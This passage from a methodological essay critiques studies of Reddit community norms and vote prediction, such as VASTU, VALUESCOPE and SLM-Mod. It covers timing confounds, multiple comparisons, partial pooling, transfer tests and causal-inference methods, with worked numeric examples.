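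*ComPO* (2024), a project on adapting language models to the preferences of different subreddits, controls for timing by keeping a pair of comments from the same thread only if the later one has more upvotes. A later comment has had less time to collect votes, so its lead is unlikely to come from timing. This is sensible for any single pair, but it creates a new problem for studying wording, because the preferred comment is always the later one.

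In the example above, the rule would keep pairs with an early LOW comment and a late HIGH one. In r/personalfinance, 27% of the late HIGH comments are supportive, compared with 58% of the early LOW ones, so support would appear to count against a comment. In r/Games, the shares are 69% and 19%, so support would appear to help. The rule reverses both signs instead of correcting them. Comparing comments that arrived at nearly the same time avoids the problem.

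The mix of comments in a community, like their timing, can flip a sign. Suppose members of two communities like a little encouragement but find gushing tiresome, and most comments are curt in the first community but already gush in the second. More support will then usually help in the first and hurt in the second, so a straight line fitted to each would slope in opposite directions. Park and colleagues avoid this by drawing a curve of predicted approval at each level of a behaviour, an idea from Jackson's Return Potential Model of 1966. But the curve still needs comments at every level, which some communities may lack. They found that r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience, is mostly sarcastic, while r/askscience is mostly serious.

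Software may also measure the same attribute better in some communities than in others. VALUESCOPE's sarcasm classifiers agreed with human annotators 83% of the time on science subreddits but only 67% on finance ones. Random measurement error pulls a slope towards zero, so a finance community could appear not to care about sarcasm because the software often fails to recognise it.

### What the correlation of 0.71 can show

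In the revised version of VASTU, Goyal and colleagues compared the importance rankings of the 11 feature groups across subreddits on the same topic. The average rank correlation between two subreddits was 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. They conclude that communities on the same topic largely share an ordering, with some variation between them. This describes the rankings reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about whether the communities share norms.

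A ranking of importance normally ignores whether a feature is rewarded or penalised. If one community rewards supportive wording strongly, first-person wording a little less and questions least, and another penalises all three in the same order, their rankings have a correlation of 1.0 even though their tastes are opposite.

The feature groups also differ in size. Cognitive language combines five features, while toxicity, readability and self-focus have one each. If a group's importance is the sum over its features, large groups will tend to rank high in every community. This alone could produce a positive correlation between communities with nothing else in common, so zero is the wrong baseline.

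An estimate from 11 groups is also imprecise. For a single pair of subreddits with a correlation of 0.71, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9. The average over all pairs is more precise, but it is hard to say by how much because each subreddit appears in two pairs.

The figure needs a comparison with subreddits on different topics, which the paper doesn't give. The 15 subreddits form 105 pairs, 15 within a topic and 90 between topics. If the average between topics is also about 0.7, the shared ordering isn't specific to advice or gaming. If it is, say, 0.3, communities on the same topic resemble one another more than they resemble other communities.

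To check whether the difference could be chance, researchers could shuffle the topic labels. They could draw a few thousand of the 1,401,400 ways to divide 15 subreddits into five groups of three, and count how often the random groups show as much agreement as the real topics do. Signed slopes would work better than importance here, because opposite tastes would then count as disagreement.

Even a clear result would not rule out artefacts, because subreddits on the same topic share more than norms. In all three advice communities, people post problems and others answer them, so the early replies may well be similar too. Comparing communities with similar documented norms but different topics and threads would be more informative.

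### How to compare slopes

To find out whether two communities treat supportive wording differently, researchers can fit the same logistic regression in each and compare the slopes. They should measure support on one common scale, such as its standard deviation over all communities. Otherwise the same preference would produce a larger slope wherever the wording varies more. (The mean signed SHAP values in VASTU's chart aren't slopes and can differ between communities that have the same slope.)

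VASTU has about 5,000 comments per community, half of them HIGH. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a slope near zero, the standard error is about

1 / √(5,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.028.

The standard error of the difference between two communities is √2 times as large, or 0.04, so their slopes must differ by about 1.96 × 0.04 = 0.08 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The slopes are in log-odds. Near a 50% chance of HIGH, a difference of 0.08 is about 2 percentage points per standard deviation of support.

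In practice the gap would have to be larger. If the other features account for half of the variation in support, the standard error rises to 0.04 and the required gap to 0.11. Comments from the same thread aren't independent, so researchers should estimate the standard error by resampling whole threads.

Testing many features also produces false alarms. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The table shows its effect, assuming the standard error of 0.028.

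| What the researchers compare | Comparisons | False alarms expected without correction | Gap needed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature in two communities, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| One feature in all pairs of communities | 105 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 11 features in all pairs | 1,155 | 58 | 0.16 |
| 80 features in all pairs | 8,400 | 420 | 0.18 |

The Bonferroni correction is strict, especially when the comparisons overlap as much as these do. But without any correction, someone who searches all 80 features for striking differences will find hundreds even if every community has the same taste.

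The search in *Decoding the Rule Book* was much larger, with a vocabulary of up to 10,000 phrases of each length from one to nine words. Kim and colleagues looked for phrases whose scores in r/Games were far above the average for other subreddits and found place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah". They infer that r/Games is unusually strict about off-topic comments. That may be right, but some of the tens of thousands of phrases will have extreme scores by chance, and any place name among them will look off-topic in a forum about games.

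Shuffling offers another way to see how much variation chance produces:

1. Subtract each community's own average from its features, so that communities no longer differ in how common each kind of wording is.
2. Assign whole threads at random to 15 fake communities of about the same size as the real ones.
3. Fit the model in each fake community and record the standard deviation of the 15 slopes for support.
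4. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the results with the standard deviation for the real communities.

If every community had the same true slope, the standard deviation would usually be close to 0.028. A value of 0.05 for the real communities would be very unlikely by chance, so it would show that the link between support and approval varies across communities. Differences in posting habits could cause that variation as easily as differences in taste.

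The communities with the most extreme slopes will usually owe part of their position to luck. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each slope towards the average of all communities:

adjusted slope = average + *w* × (slope − average), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

Here *s* is the standard error of a slope and τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes. Suppose the average estimated slope is 0.05 and the estimate for r/personalfinance is 0.15. If the 15 estimated slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05, their variance is 0.0025, of which about 0.0008 is noise. That leaves τ² = 0.0017, so *w* = 0.68 and the adjusted slope is about 0.12. If the standard deviation were 0.03 instead, nearly all the variation would be noise and the adjusted slope would be about 0.06.

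Researchers could also partially pool the three advice communities' slopes towards their average, but this would make the slopes agree more by construction, so they would have to test agreement on the unadjusted slopes. Partial pooling also would not remove an artefact that all the communities share, because the artefact would shift the average too.

### Does each community need its own model?

If communities weigh the same attributes differently, separate models for each community should predict better than one model trained on all of them. Spangher and colleagues tested this on their moderation data from nine subreddits. They refitted the weights within each subreddit, keeping the same written criteria, fitting method and language model for scoring posts.

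| Subreddits | AUROC, pooled model | AUROC, separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Five about humour | 0.714 | 0.727 to 0.802 |
| Four about books and stories | 0.606 | 0.696 to 0.837 |

They conclude that much of what the pooled criteria seemed unable to capture was disagreement between communities about which criteria matter. All nine separate models beat their pooled counterparts, but part of the improvement could come from how AUROC works. The pooled figure also depends on comparing posts across subreddits, such as removed posts in r/books with kept posts in r/nosleep, a horror fiction subreddit. If the model gives all r/nosleep posts higher scores, its pooled AUROC falls even when it ranks the posts within each subreddit well. A fairer test would also score the pooled model within each subreddit.

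The same team made that kind of comparison on eight other tasks, where separate models did worse than pooled ones. For predicting story upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, divided by genre, the average AUROC within a genre was 0.653 for the pooled model and 0.645 for separate ones. For predicting which company press releases news outlets would pick up, the average was 0.689 for the pooled model and 0.583 for separate ones. Spangher and colleagues attribute this to how little data each separate model had to fit. Shrinking the separate models halfway towards the pooled one recovered part of the loss, but they never beat the pooled model.

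The moderation results show that communities can differ greatly in what gets a post removed, but they don't show the same for votes. Fitting a separate model for each community also requires enough data. The nine moderation fits used between 7,324 and 28,342 posts each, more than VASTU has for any community. The advantage of VASTU's local models is some evidence that the weights differ between its communities, though not necessarily because of differences in taste.

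Criteria that look specific to one group may not be. In another experiment, Spangher and colleagues predicted which public comments on proposed US regulations would receive a response from the responsible agency. They searched for new criteria separately for each of 14 agencies. On average, adding an agency's own criteria changed AUROC by −0.002, while adding criteria found for the other agencies changed it by +0.001. An analyst who read only the lists might have thought each one described that agency's preferences.

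### Write the predictions down first

Posted rules are a natural source of predictions, but researchers usually consult them after seeing the results. Park and colleagues found that three politics subreddits disliked very casual comments and explained this with rules such as "no disinformation" and "no trolling". Disinformation can be written formally, so it isn't clear that the rules predict this result. Kim and colleagues found that phrases like "should I use" predicted removal in r/fantasyfootball, then found a rule against separate threads about one's own team. The match is plausible, but they couldn't tell from their data which comments came from such threads.

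Another comparison in VALUESCOPE comes closer to testing a prediction. In 2021, dissatisfied members of r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky share trading, founded r/wallstreetbetsnew as a less toxic place for serious discussion. One would therefore expect its members to reward support more and jokes less. Park and colleagues compared predicted scores for comments and generated rewrites, and found that the new subreddit's preferences moved in both directions and came to resemble those of r/stocks and r/pennystocks. This is only one case, but it is more convincing than a rule found afterwards because the founders' aim predates the data.

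VASTU's communities allow more specific predictions, including some that cut across its topics. VASTU puts both r/AskHistorians and r/IAmA in its Q&A group, but r/AskHistorians is known for rigorous answers in a neutral tone, while people on r/IAmA answer questions about themselves. r/AskHistorians is more like r/askscience, which VASTU puts under science, in that both demand expert answers. If the slopes reflect norms, those for r/AskHistorians should be closer to r/askscience's than to r/IAmA's. If they mainly reflect something the Q&A communities share, such as the form of their threads, they should be closer to r/IAmA's.

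Similarly, because r/legaladvice has a rule against personal anecdotes, first-person wording should have a lower slope there than in r/personalfinance. Deletions by moderators could make this prediction fail, as in the history forum example. Rules are also an incomplete guide. When Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT each subreddit's official rules, its average AUROC for predicting removals fell from 0.72 to 0.63, although the rules helped in some communities, including r/Games.

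Survey answers are more direct, but researchers would have to add a question about supportive wording. They could describe two replies that give the same advice, one of which begins with encouragement, and ask members of all 15 communities which they would rather upvote. They would then check whether the communities that favour encouragement most also have the largest slopes for support. With 15 communities, a rank correlation of about 0.52 would be significant at the 5% level.

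Whoever writes the predictions should not have seen VASTU's chart. They should name the features, the communities, the expected direction of each difference and the result that would count as failure, and publish the list before anyone fits the model to new data. Someone guessing the direction of 12 independent differences has only a 2% chance of getting 10 or more right.

Researchers should also write down the slope that timing predicts in each community. They can do this without looking at votes, by measuring how much more supportive early comments are than late ones. In the worked example, timing would predict a positive slope in r/personalfinance and a negative one in r/Games, while a survey would predict a positive slope in both. r/Games would therefore be much more informative, because the two explanations predict different signs there.

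## Test on held-out communities and new data

A standard test of whether a model has learned something general is to try it on data unlike its training data. For community norms, the result is inconclusive, because a model that has learned a purely local norm should fail on other communities, and a model that has only learned to recognise early replies may succeed.

Researchers can learn more by changing the norms and the artefacts separately. They can collect new data from r/personalfinance by a different method, which changes the artefacts but leaves the members' norms roughly the same. They can also run comments from r/Games through the original pipeline to change the norms while keeping the artefacts.

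### Reading a transfer table

In this hypothetical example with invented AUROCs, a model trained on r/personalfinance is tested on six sets of comments, all from the same nine months. The old pipeline is VASTU's. The new pipeline uses an archive that stored each comment within minutes of posting. It keeps short comments and bases its labels on comparisons between comments posted to the same thread at nearly the same time.

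| Test community | Old pipeline | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| r/personalfinance | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| An advice community with similar posted rules | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| r/Games | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The 0.74 is the ordinary test result, measured on threads the model didn't see in training. Norms, proxies, confounders and artefacts could all have contributed to it.

The model scored 0.68 on data from the same members in the same months, so a change of taste can't explain the drop from 0.74. Part of the 0.74 may have come from the old pipeline or the advantage of replying early. But the new labels may instead be noisier, so researchers should also train a second model on the new r/personalfinance data. If that model reaches only 0.69, the old one performs almost as well on the new data as a model trained on it, but if it reaches 0.75, the old one was relying on cues that no longer work.

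In r/Games, the 0.47 suggests that the model scored 0.61 because of something the two old datasets had in common, rather than because of a shared norm. A score well below 0.5, such as 0.40, would mean that the model had found something r/Games members react to, but in the opposite direction from what it predicted.

The 0.69 has the same weakness as the 0.61 because it also comes from the old pipeline. The 0.64 is the table's best evidence of a norm, because both the members and the pipeline changed in that test. It could still reflect a proxy if kind replies contain better advice in both communities.

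Small differences between cells may be noise. With 500 HIGH and 500 LOW test comments, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a difference between two such cells must be about 0.045 to be statistically significant. The test can use all 5,000 comments from the other two communities, because the model trained on none of them.

AUROC also measures the combined effect of every cue the model uses. The model could still score 0.68 by recognising sound budgeting advice, even if supportive wording no longer predicted anything. To answer the question about support, researchers should fill in the same table with the slope for supportive wording in each cell.

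### Later data

Data from a later period are easier to obtain than a second archive from 2016, but the community's norms may have changed by then, along with other things. If a model trained on comments from 2016 fails on comments from 2026, members may have grown tired of encouragement, or the correlation the model learned may never have reflected their taste.

Testing on several periods would help to distinguish a fading norm from an artefact of the data pipeline. The norm should weaken gradually from year to year, whereas the artefact should disappear as soon as the pipeline changes. Researchers can also run one month of comments through both the old and new pipelines to measure the effect of the new pipeline separately from any change over time.

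Nobody has tested a trained VASTU model on later data. The benchmark covers nine months, so researchers could train a model on the first six and test it on the last three. That would be a weak test of whether the model learned lasting norms, but it would catch a model that relied on the news of particular weeks.

The closest existing evidence is the earlier finding by Goyal's team that, in both 2016 and 2022, prosocial comments did worse in most subreddits with a significant result. A quirk of one year's news is therefore unlikely to explain the finding. But the comparison used the same kind of label in both years, so visibility could have produced the same result twice.

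### What VASTU's local and global models show

VASTU has no held-out communities either, since its global models were trained on comments from all 15 subreddits. Its local models had a higher AUROC than the global ones, by 0.04 for logistic regression but only 0.01 for the other model types. Goyal and colleagues suggest that more powerful models can partly make up for the lack of community-specific training.

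A small example shows how that could happen. Suppose 60% of HIGH comments and 40% of LOW comments in r/personalfinance are supportive, with the percentages reversed in r/Games. A local model that uses only supportive wording gets an AUROC of 0.60 in each community. In the pooled data, half of the HIGH comments and half of the LOW comments are supportive, so a global logistic regression with only this feature gets 0.50. A neural network can use words like "mortgage" to identify the community and apply the right rule, which brings the AUROC back to 0.60.

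The local model would beat the global logistic regression by the same 0.10 whether the two communities' members have different tastes or supportive people reply early in one community and late in the other.

A small gap doesn't show that the communities share norms, either. The flexible model in the example has no gap, even though the two communities are opposites. VASTU's local models also had only about 4,000 training comments each, compared with 60,000 for the global models, which probably reduced the local models' advantage.

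DialogRPT, the Reddit-wide score predictor, is the closest the paper comes to a transfer test. Its AUROC of 0.59 means that some of what predicts scores across Reddit also works in these 15 communities. That could be a widely shared taste or features typical of early comments. Goyal and colleagues take its weaker performance to mean that Reddit-wide patterns don't capture community-specific approval. However, VASTU's global models, which don't use a separate model for each community, also beat it by 0.06 to 0.14. Most of the improvement from 0.59 to the local ModernBERT's 0.74 therefore comes from training on VASTU's data, whether locally or globally. This training fits the models more closely to the 15 communities, but also to the benchmark's months, filters and cutoffs.

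DialogRPT isn't a clean held-out test in any case, because its Reddit training data may well include these subreddits. A better test would need no new data:

1. Train a model on 14 communities and test it on the fifteenth, then repeat this for every community.
2. Compare each result with the global model's AUROC within that community. The difference is what the community's own comments add when the model already knows the other 14.
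3. Leave out all three communities on a topic and test on each of them. If accuracy in r/personalfinance falls much further without r/legaladvice and r/DIY than without two other communities, the advice communities share something that the rest don't.

The last comparison can't show whether the communities share norms or the form of their threads. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on data from a new pipeline.

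### What happened when researchers moved moderation models

More evidence on transfer exists for comments that moderators remove. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes an analysis of over 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. The researchers had a classifier for each subreddit and looked for comments that at least 85 of the 100 would remove. From these they identified eight "macro norms", such as those against racist and homophobic slurs and against abusing moderators.

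Agreement among so many classifiers is a demanding test, but the classifiers only predict removals. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), which uses the same eight norms, notes that some subreddits explicitly permit content that breaks them, such as vulgar comments. One of the eight categories also includes comments both for and against Donald Trump, depending on which subreddit removed them. The researchers suggest that moderators remove these comments because they disrupt discussion. The classifiers may also have learned to flag the topic itself, which would make them agree even when their communities hold opposite views.

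Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, fine-tuned three small language models separately on each of 15 subreddits to predict comment removals, then tested them on other subreddits to measure transfer. The table shows accuracy on the three target subreddits they discuss in detail. The second column is the accuracy from giving every comment the same answer, and the third is the average accuracy of the three models trained on the target itself.

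| Target | Same answer every time | Trained on the target | Trained elsewhere, average | Trained elsewhere, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askscience | 50% | 72% | 58% | 65% |
| r/IAmA | about 60% | 78% | 64% | 75% |
| r/movies | 50% | 83% | 69% | 80% |

The paper describes its data as half removed and half kept comments, but the precision, recall and accuracy of the untuned models imply that only about 40% of r/IAmA's test comments were removed ones. A program that kept everything would be right about 60% of the time, and the average outside model barely improves on that. In r/movies, outside models beat a constant answer by more than half the margin of models trained on r/movies itself.

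The last column makes the outside models look better than they are, because it shows the best of 42, picked after seeing the results. The best models for r/askscience came from r/science and r/history, which seem to share its standard for serious answers. The best models for r/movies came from r/nba and r/aww, a forum for cute animal pictures, and it is much harder to say what standard those communities share.

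Zhan and colleagues also tested whether models transfer better between subreddits with similar posted rules. They found a significant positive correlation in 2 of 45 tests, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. Each test had 14 source communities, so it could detect only correlations above about 0.46, and a modest relationship remains possible. They measured similarity with embeddings of the rules, which may reflect subject matter as much as the conduct the rules govern. For the transfer table, it would be better to have people match individual rules, such as a ban on anecdotes, before anyone sees the results.

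A model trained on a community's own data isn't always the best one for that community. In r/AskReddit, models trained on ten other communities did better than the Llama and Gemma models trained on r/AskReddit itself, though they can't have learned any norm peculiar to it. Removals in r/AskReddit may be too inconsistent for a local model to learn much from them, or its moderators may mainly enforce rules that are common elsewhere.

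Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, fine-tuned one model on each of seven subreddits, then had the models vote on whether to remove comments from 30 subreddits not used in training. The best version had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.656 for the best single model trained on all seven communities together. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed) and recall (the share of removed comments that the model flagged).

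If half of the test comments were removed ones, a program that flagged every comment would have scored slightly higher than the pooled model did. Its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. (The paper calls its measure Micro-F1, but its figures for individual subreddits match the F1 for removed comments that one can calculate from SLM-Mod's precision and recall.) The AUC results in an appendix to the MoMoE paper are therefore a better guide to how much transferred.

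With one of the base models, the F1 of the combined community experts ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch. Another set of experts, each trained on one kind of rule violation, scored between 0.58 and 0.69 across communities. Goyal and colleagues attribute this narrower range to kinds of violation that many communities share. But a model that flags nearly everything would also score about 0.67 in every community with balanced data, so the narrow range is weak evidence of shared norms.

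Adding more community experts generally helped. Once all seven counted equally, it no longer mattered which of them came from communities similar to the target. Whatever transferred was therefore probably common to many subreddits, but it could include shared artefacts, because the training and test comments came from the same collection of removals. None of these studies shows that preferences expressed in votes transfer in the same way.

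### Tests with prompted models on thousands of communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) does use votes. It covers 6,919 Reddit communities between December 2020 and September 2025. In one task, a language model reads a profile of a community and a question, then tries to pick the response the community preferred from about four options. The best of 17 models was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

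This test differs from holding out a community. The models were not trained on the benchmark's labels, but another language model had written the profiles from each subreddit's most upvoted posts and from top comments, so the profiles already contain information about what won votes. If a profile drew on the same thread as the question, it could even contain hints about the answer.

Accuracy was also lower in communities with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei relate this to the amount of data available about each community. Large language models were probably pretrained on many threads from the biggest subreddits, so leaving a community out of a benchmark's training data doesn't make it new to the model. A proper test would need threads written after the model's training data ended.

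In another task, models had to identify a community from a question, some responses and the distribution of votes among them. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. When Lin and Wei removed the votes, it kept 92% of that accuracy and was still right about 78% of the time. It could do this from topic and vocabulary alone, without knowing what the community approves of.

Lin and Wei also fine-tuned a small model on their community preferences, but they tested it on survey responses rather than on the votes of communities left out of its training.

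### Invariant causal prediction

Readers have to compare the results in the transfer table by eye. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives a formal method for using several datasets, called environments, to look for causes. The method assumes that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, even when those causes become more or less common. Other correlations can change between environments.

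Write *Y* for the outcome and *X*_S for a set *S* of attributes. In the linear version, *S* passes the test if a single equation fits every environment *e*:

*Y*ᵉ = μ + γ · *X*ᵉ_S + εᵉ,

where the intercept μ and the slopes γ are the same in every environment. The error ε must also have the same distribution everywhere and be independent of the attributes in *S*. The method tries every possible set and keeps only those attributes that appear in all the sets that pass. If the true causes pass at significance level α, then

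P(kept attributes ⊆ true causes) ≥ 1 − α.

At α = 0.05, the method therefore names a false cause at most 5% of the time. It may miss true causes, and with only one environment it names none. (For a yes-or-no outcome such as HIGH, researchers can fit a logistic regression and check whether its average error is the same in each environment.)

Here is how it could work in r/personalfinance with two periods as environments. In period A, half of the 2,000 comments are early, and 60% of the early and 20% of the late ones are supportive. In period B, only 500 of 2,000 are early, and the supportive shares are 30% and 10%. As before, 40% of early and 10% of late comments are HIGH if tone has no effect. If there is a norm of support, supportive wording adds 5 percentage points to both figures. With enough data, the four possible sets give these results:

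| Attributes in the set | Tone has no effect | Members reward support |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails |
| Supportive wording | Fails | Fails |
| Early arrival | Passes | Fails |
| Both | Passes | Passes |
| **In every passing set** | **Early arrival** | **Both** |

When tone has no effect, supportive wording fails as a predictor on its own because 32.5% of supportive comments are HIGH in period A, compared with 25% in period B. The apparent predictive value of supportive wording depends on the share of supportive comments that arrived early. The difference between the periods disappears once the equation includes whether a comment arrived early.

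The method needs a lot of data here. If members do reward support, the only sign that early arrival isn't the sole cause is that 43% of early comments are HIGH in period A and 41.5% in period B. With 1,000 early comments in period A and 500 in period B, the standard error of that 1.5-point difference is about 2.7 points, so the method would usually miss it and report early arrival as the only cause. The norm would be easier to detect if the tone of comments changed more between periods.

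### Why the environments should lie within one community

The method assumes that only the attributes change how the outcome comes about, which Peters and colleagues express as a ban on interventions on the outcome itself. Communities with different norms violate this assumption. If supportive wording adds 5 points in r/personalfinance and subtracts 5 in r/Games, no single slope fits both. The set containing the true causes then fails the test, and the guarantee no longer holds. The method may reject every set or accept a wrong one by coincidence.

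Treating VASTU's 15 subreddits as 15 environments would therefore assume that the differences the benchmark is meant to capture don't exist. Dividing one community's data into environments is safer, provided its norms stay stable across them. Peters and colleagues allow researchers to divide a dataset by any variable the outcome can't affect, such as one that comes earlier in time. Researchers could therefore use the month of posting, but not a comment's final position in the thread, because votes help determine that position.

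If researchers label the top 5% of comments in each month HIGH, or balance HIGH and LOW within each month, the share of HIGH comments is the same every month. The empty set of attributes then passes the simple test of average errors, so the method identifies no causes, regardless of what members value. Using one score cutoff for all months avoids this, but researchers then have to include traffic among the attributes because busier months produce higher scores.

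Peters and colleagues mainly consider cases without hidden variables that influence the outcome. In r/personalfinance, the quality of the advice is likely to be such a variable. If kind replies contain better advice in every month, the link between supportive wording and approval will be as stable as it would be if supportiveness were a norm. The method could then identify supportive wording as a cause even though members were voting only for the advice, unless the attributes included ratings of advice quality.

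## Estimate causal effects from existing posts

Most researchers who estimate causal effects from existing posts adjust for the other variables they have measured and check whether wording is still associated with the score. The causal question is whether a given post would have scored higher in its community with a particular attribute, such as supportive wording. For comment *i* in r/personalfinance, let *Y*ᵢ(1) be the score with supportive wording and *Y*ᵢ(0) the score without it. The effect is *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0), but each comment exists in only one version, so only one of the two scores is observed.

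An approach called selection on observables fills in the missing outcome from similar comments. It assumes that, among comments with the same measured background *Z* (the author's history, the hour of posting and so on), wording is unrelated to how well a comment would have done either way:

(*Y*(0), *Y*(1)) ⊥ *S* | *Z*.

In the earlier example of 2,000 comments, including posting time in *Z* is enough to show that tone has no effect. But if kind replies also contain better advice, and *Z* includes no measure of advice quality, the same calculation would give a positive effect even if tone had none. Researchers can't confirm the assumption from the data because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

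### How *The Language of Approval* estimates effects

Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, applied this approach to 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, dated May to September 2020. These are the posts that open threads, whereas VASTU contains comments. A post counts as highly upvoted if its score is in the top quarter for its subreddit and month. For each of these, the team drew three comparison posts from the bottom half of scores in the same subreddit on the same day, which gave about 813,000 posts in total. The analysis then had four steps:

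1. Measure each author's posting rate, removal rate, average score and average number of awards in the first two weeks of May. Account age and the date of the post complete the background variables *Z*.
2. Within each subreddit, predict from *Z* alone how likely each post is to be highly upvoted, and sort the posts into ten risk strata.
3. Drop strata with too few posts of either kind, or in which highly upvoted and comparison posts still differ too much on *Z*.
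4. Fit one logistic regression to the remaining posts.

The regression is

logit P(rewardedᵢ) = α + β·*A*ᵢ + θ·(*A*ᵢ × newᵢ) + γ·*Z*ᵢ + μ(subreddit, stratum) + δ(day) + η(hour).

*A* lists more than 100 attributes of the text, and β holds their slopes. The θ terms let those slopes differ for accounts less than 90 days old. The last three terms are fixed effects, which are separate constants for each combination of subreddit and stratum, each calendar day, and each hour of the day. The equation therefore compares posts from the same subreddit whose authors had similar prospects, and adjusts for when they posted.

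This improves on VASTU's models, which had no information about authors or timing. However, the author histories become outdated, because the history used for a late September post comes from early May. The design also requires every author to have posted by May 14, so every account in the data was at least 90 days old by August 12. The results for newcomers therefore cover only the first part of the period.

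### What the odds ratios show

The table gives odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each attribute. A dash means the study reports no statistically significant effect.

| Attribute | Upvotes | Awards | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion prompts rather than narrow help requests | 1.43 | 1.15 | – |
| Readability | 1.40 | – | – |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 0.81 | – |
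| Toxicity | 0.95 | – | – |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.97 | 0.98 | – |
| Adverbs | 1.05 | 0.98 | – |
| Words about money | – | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Sadness words | 1.01 | – | 1.06 |
| Words about power | – | – | 0.94 |

Changes in odds look larger than changes in probability. A quarter of the posts in the upvote analysis are highly upvoted, so a typical post starts at 25%. One standard deviation more readability raises that to about 32%, and one standard deviation more questions lowers it to about 19%. Toxicity and tentative words each lower it by less than one percentage point. (One passage gives the readability figure per point on the Flesch scale. The team standardised every feature, so it must be per standard deviation.)

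The regression doesn't include a measure of supportive wording. The nearest attributes are positive emotion words (1.04), words of agreement such as "OK" (1.02), and politeness, which had no significant effect on upvotes. The study therefore offers little evidence that Reddit in general rewards a kind tone in posts, and it doesn't test this for r/personalfinance.

Awards and gold cost money, and Goyal and colleagues interpret the differences between the columns as evidence that free votes and paid endorsements express different kinds of value. The result for adverbs supports this, because their effect is significant in both columns, with opposite signs. The dashes are much weaker evidence. The gold analysis has about 54,000 posts, so its standard errors should be around four times as large as those for upvotes. It could easily miss effects that the larger sample detects. All three outcomes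 also depend on visibility.

To check stability, the team divided the five months into two periods and repeated the analysis in each. The log odds ratios from the two periods had a correlation of 0.764. This figure includes only statistically significant features, which excludes many of the noisiest estimates. It also depends heavily on a few large effects. In the upvote results for the whole period, discussion prompts, readability and questions account for more than 90% of the summed squares of the significant log odds ratios. The correlation could therefore be high mainly because these three effects kept the same direction. A confounder present all summer would also produce stable estimates.

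### One slope for 100 communities

Each subreddit has its own base rate of success in the equation, but β is the same for all of them, so it estimates an average effect and can't establish that any particular community has a norm. The slope for questions, ln(0.71) = −0.34, could be the same everywhere, or it could be roughly −0.60 in 70 subreddits and +0.27 in the other 30, where questions would help. Politeness might have no average effect because nobody cares about it, or because some communities like it and others dislike it.

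To find out, researchers would replace β·*A*ᵢ with

(β + *b*ₛ)·*A*ᵢ,

where *b*ₛ is the amount by which subreddit *s* departs from the average slope. The evidence for community-specific effects would be a set of *b*ₛ values that vary more than chance allows. The team already does something similar for newcomers. Readability has an odds ratio of 1.40 for established accounts, and the interaction term multiplies it by 1.18, which gives 1.65 for new ones.

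The data are large enough to estimate a slope for each subreddit. With about 8,100 posts per subreddit, a quarter of them highly upvoted, the standard error of a subreddit's own slope would be at least 0.026, about the same as for VASTU's communities. A slope of −0.34 for questions would be easy to detect in a typical subreddit. The average slope for toxicity, −0.05, is only about twice the standard error, so researchers would need partial pooling to say much about toxicity in any one community.

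The study's prediction results are some evidence that the slopes vary. XGBoost models trained on single subreddits had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for one model trained on all 100. In the ten subreddits with the largest gains, the local model's AUROC was 0.10 to 0.23 higher than the global model's. But in another ten it was 0.10 to 0.17 lower, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that these communities are mostly about memes and pictures, which text features capture poorly. Neither result shows which attributes have different effects in different subreddits.

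### Do the signs agree with VASTU's?

In VASTU, Goyal and colleagues found broadly positive attributions for readable comments, which matches the positive average effect the later study found for readable posts. The results for questions match only in part. The average effect for posts is negative, and VASTU's attributions are also negative in advice and politics, but they are positive in science and Q&A.

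Both findings may be true, because questions can help in some communities even if their average effect is negative. Questions also serve different purposes in posts and comments. A post that asks a question is often a request for help, while r/IAmA exists so that commenters can question the guest. The two studies also use different subreddits and cutoffs, and their data are more than three years apart. Most importantly, VASTU's mean signed SHAP values aren't slopes, so even perfect agreement between the signs would be weak confirmation.

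The later study is more useful for explaining an odd result in VASTU, where reasoning words counted slightly against comments in politics and science. VASTU groups words for causation, insight, certainty and tentativeness together. In the later study's posts, causation words have an odds ratio of 1.02 and tentative words 0.97. If comments work the same way, the group combines a small advantage with a small penalty, so a negative total wouldn't mean members dislike reasoning.

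### Topic, pictures and the balance check

The equation has no variable for what a post links to or shows, and many Reddit posts are images. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) reports that more than 400 subreddits each had over 5,000 image submissions. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that visual content probably plays a substantial role and that their analysis can't account for it.

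A made-up subreddit shows how much this could matter. Half of its 2,000 posts are pictures and half are text. Users highly upvote 40% of the picture posts and 10% of the text posts. Questions have no effect on votes, but they are much more common in text posts.

| | Pictures | Text posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a question | 40 of 100 highly upvoted | 50 of 500 | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Without a question | 360 of 900 | 50 of 500 | 410 of 1,400 (29%) |

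The odds ratio for containing a question is 0.43, or about 0.68 per standard deviation. This is slightly further from 1 than the study's 0.71, and it comes entirely from the posts' format. Adjusting for author history wouldn't help if the same people post both pictures and questions.

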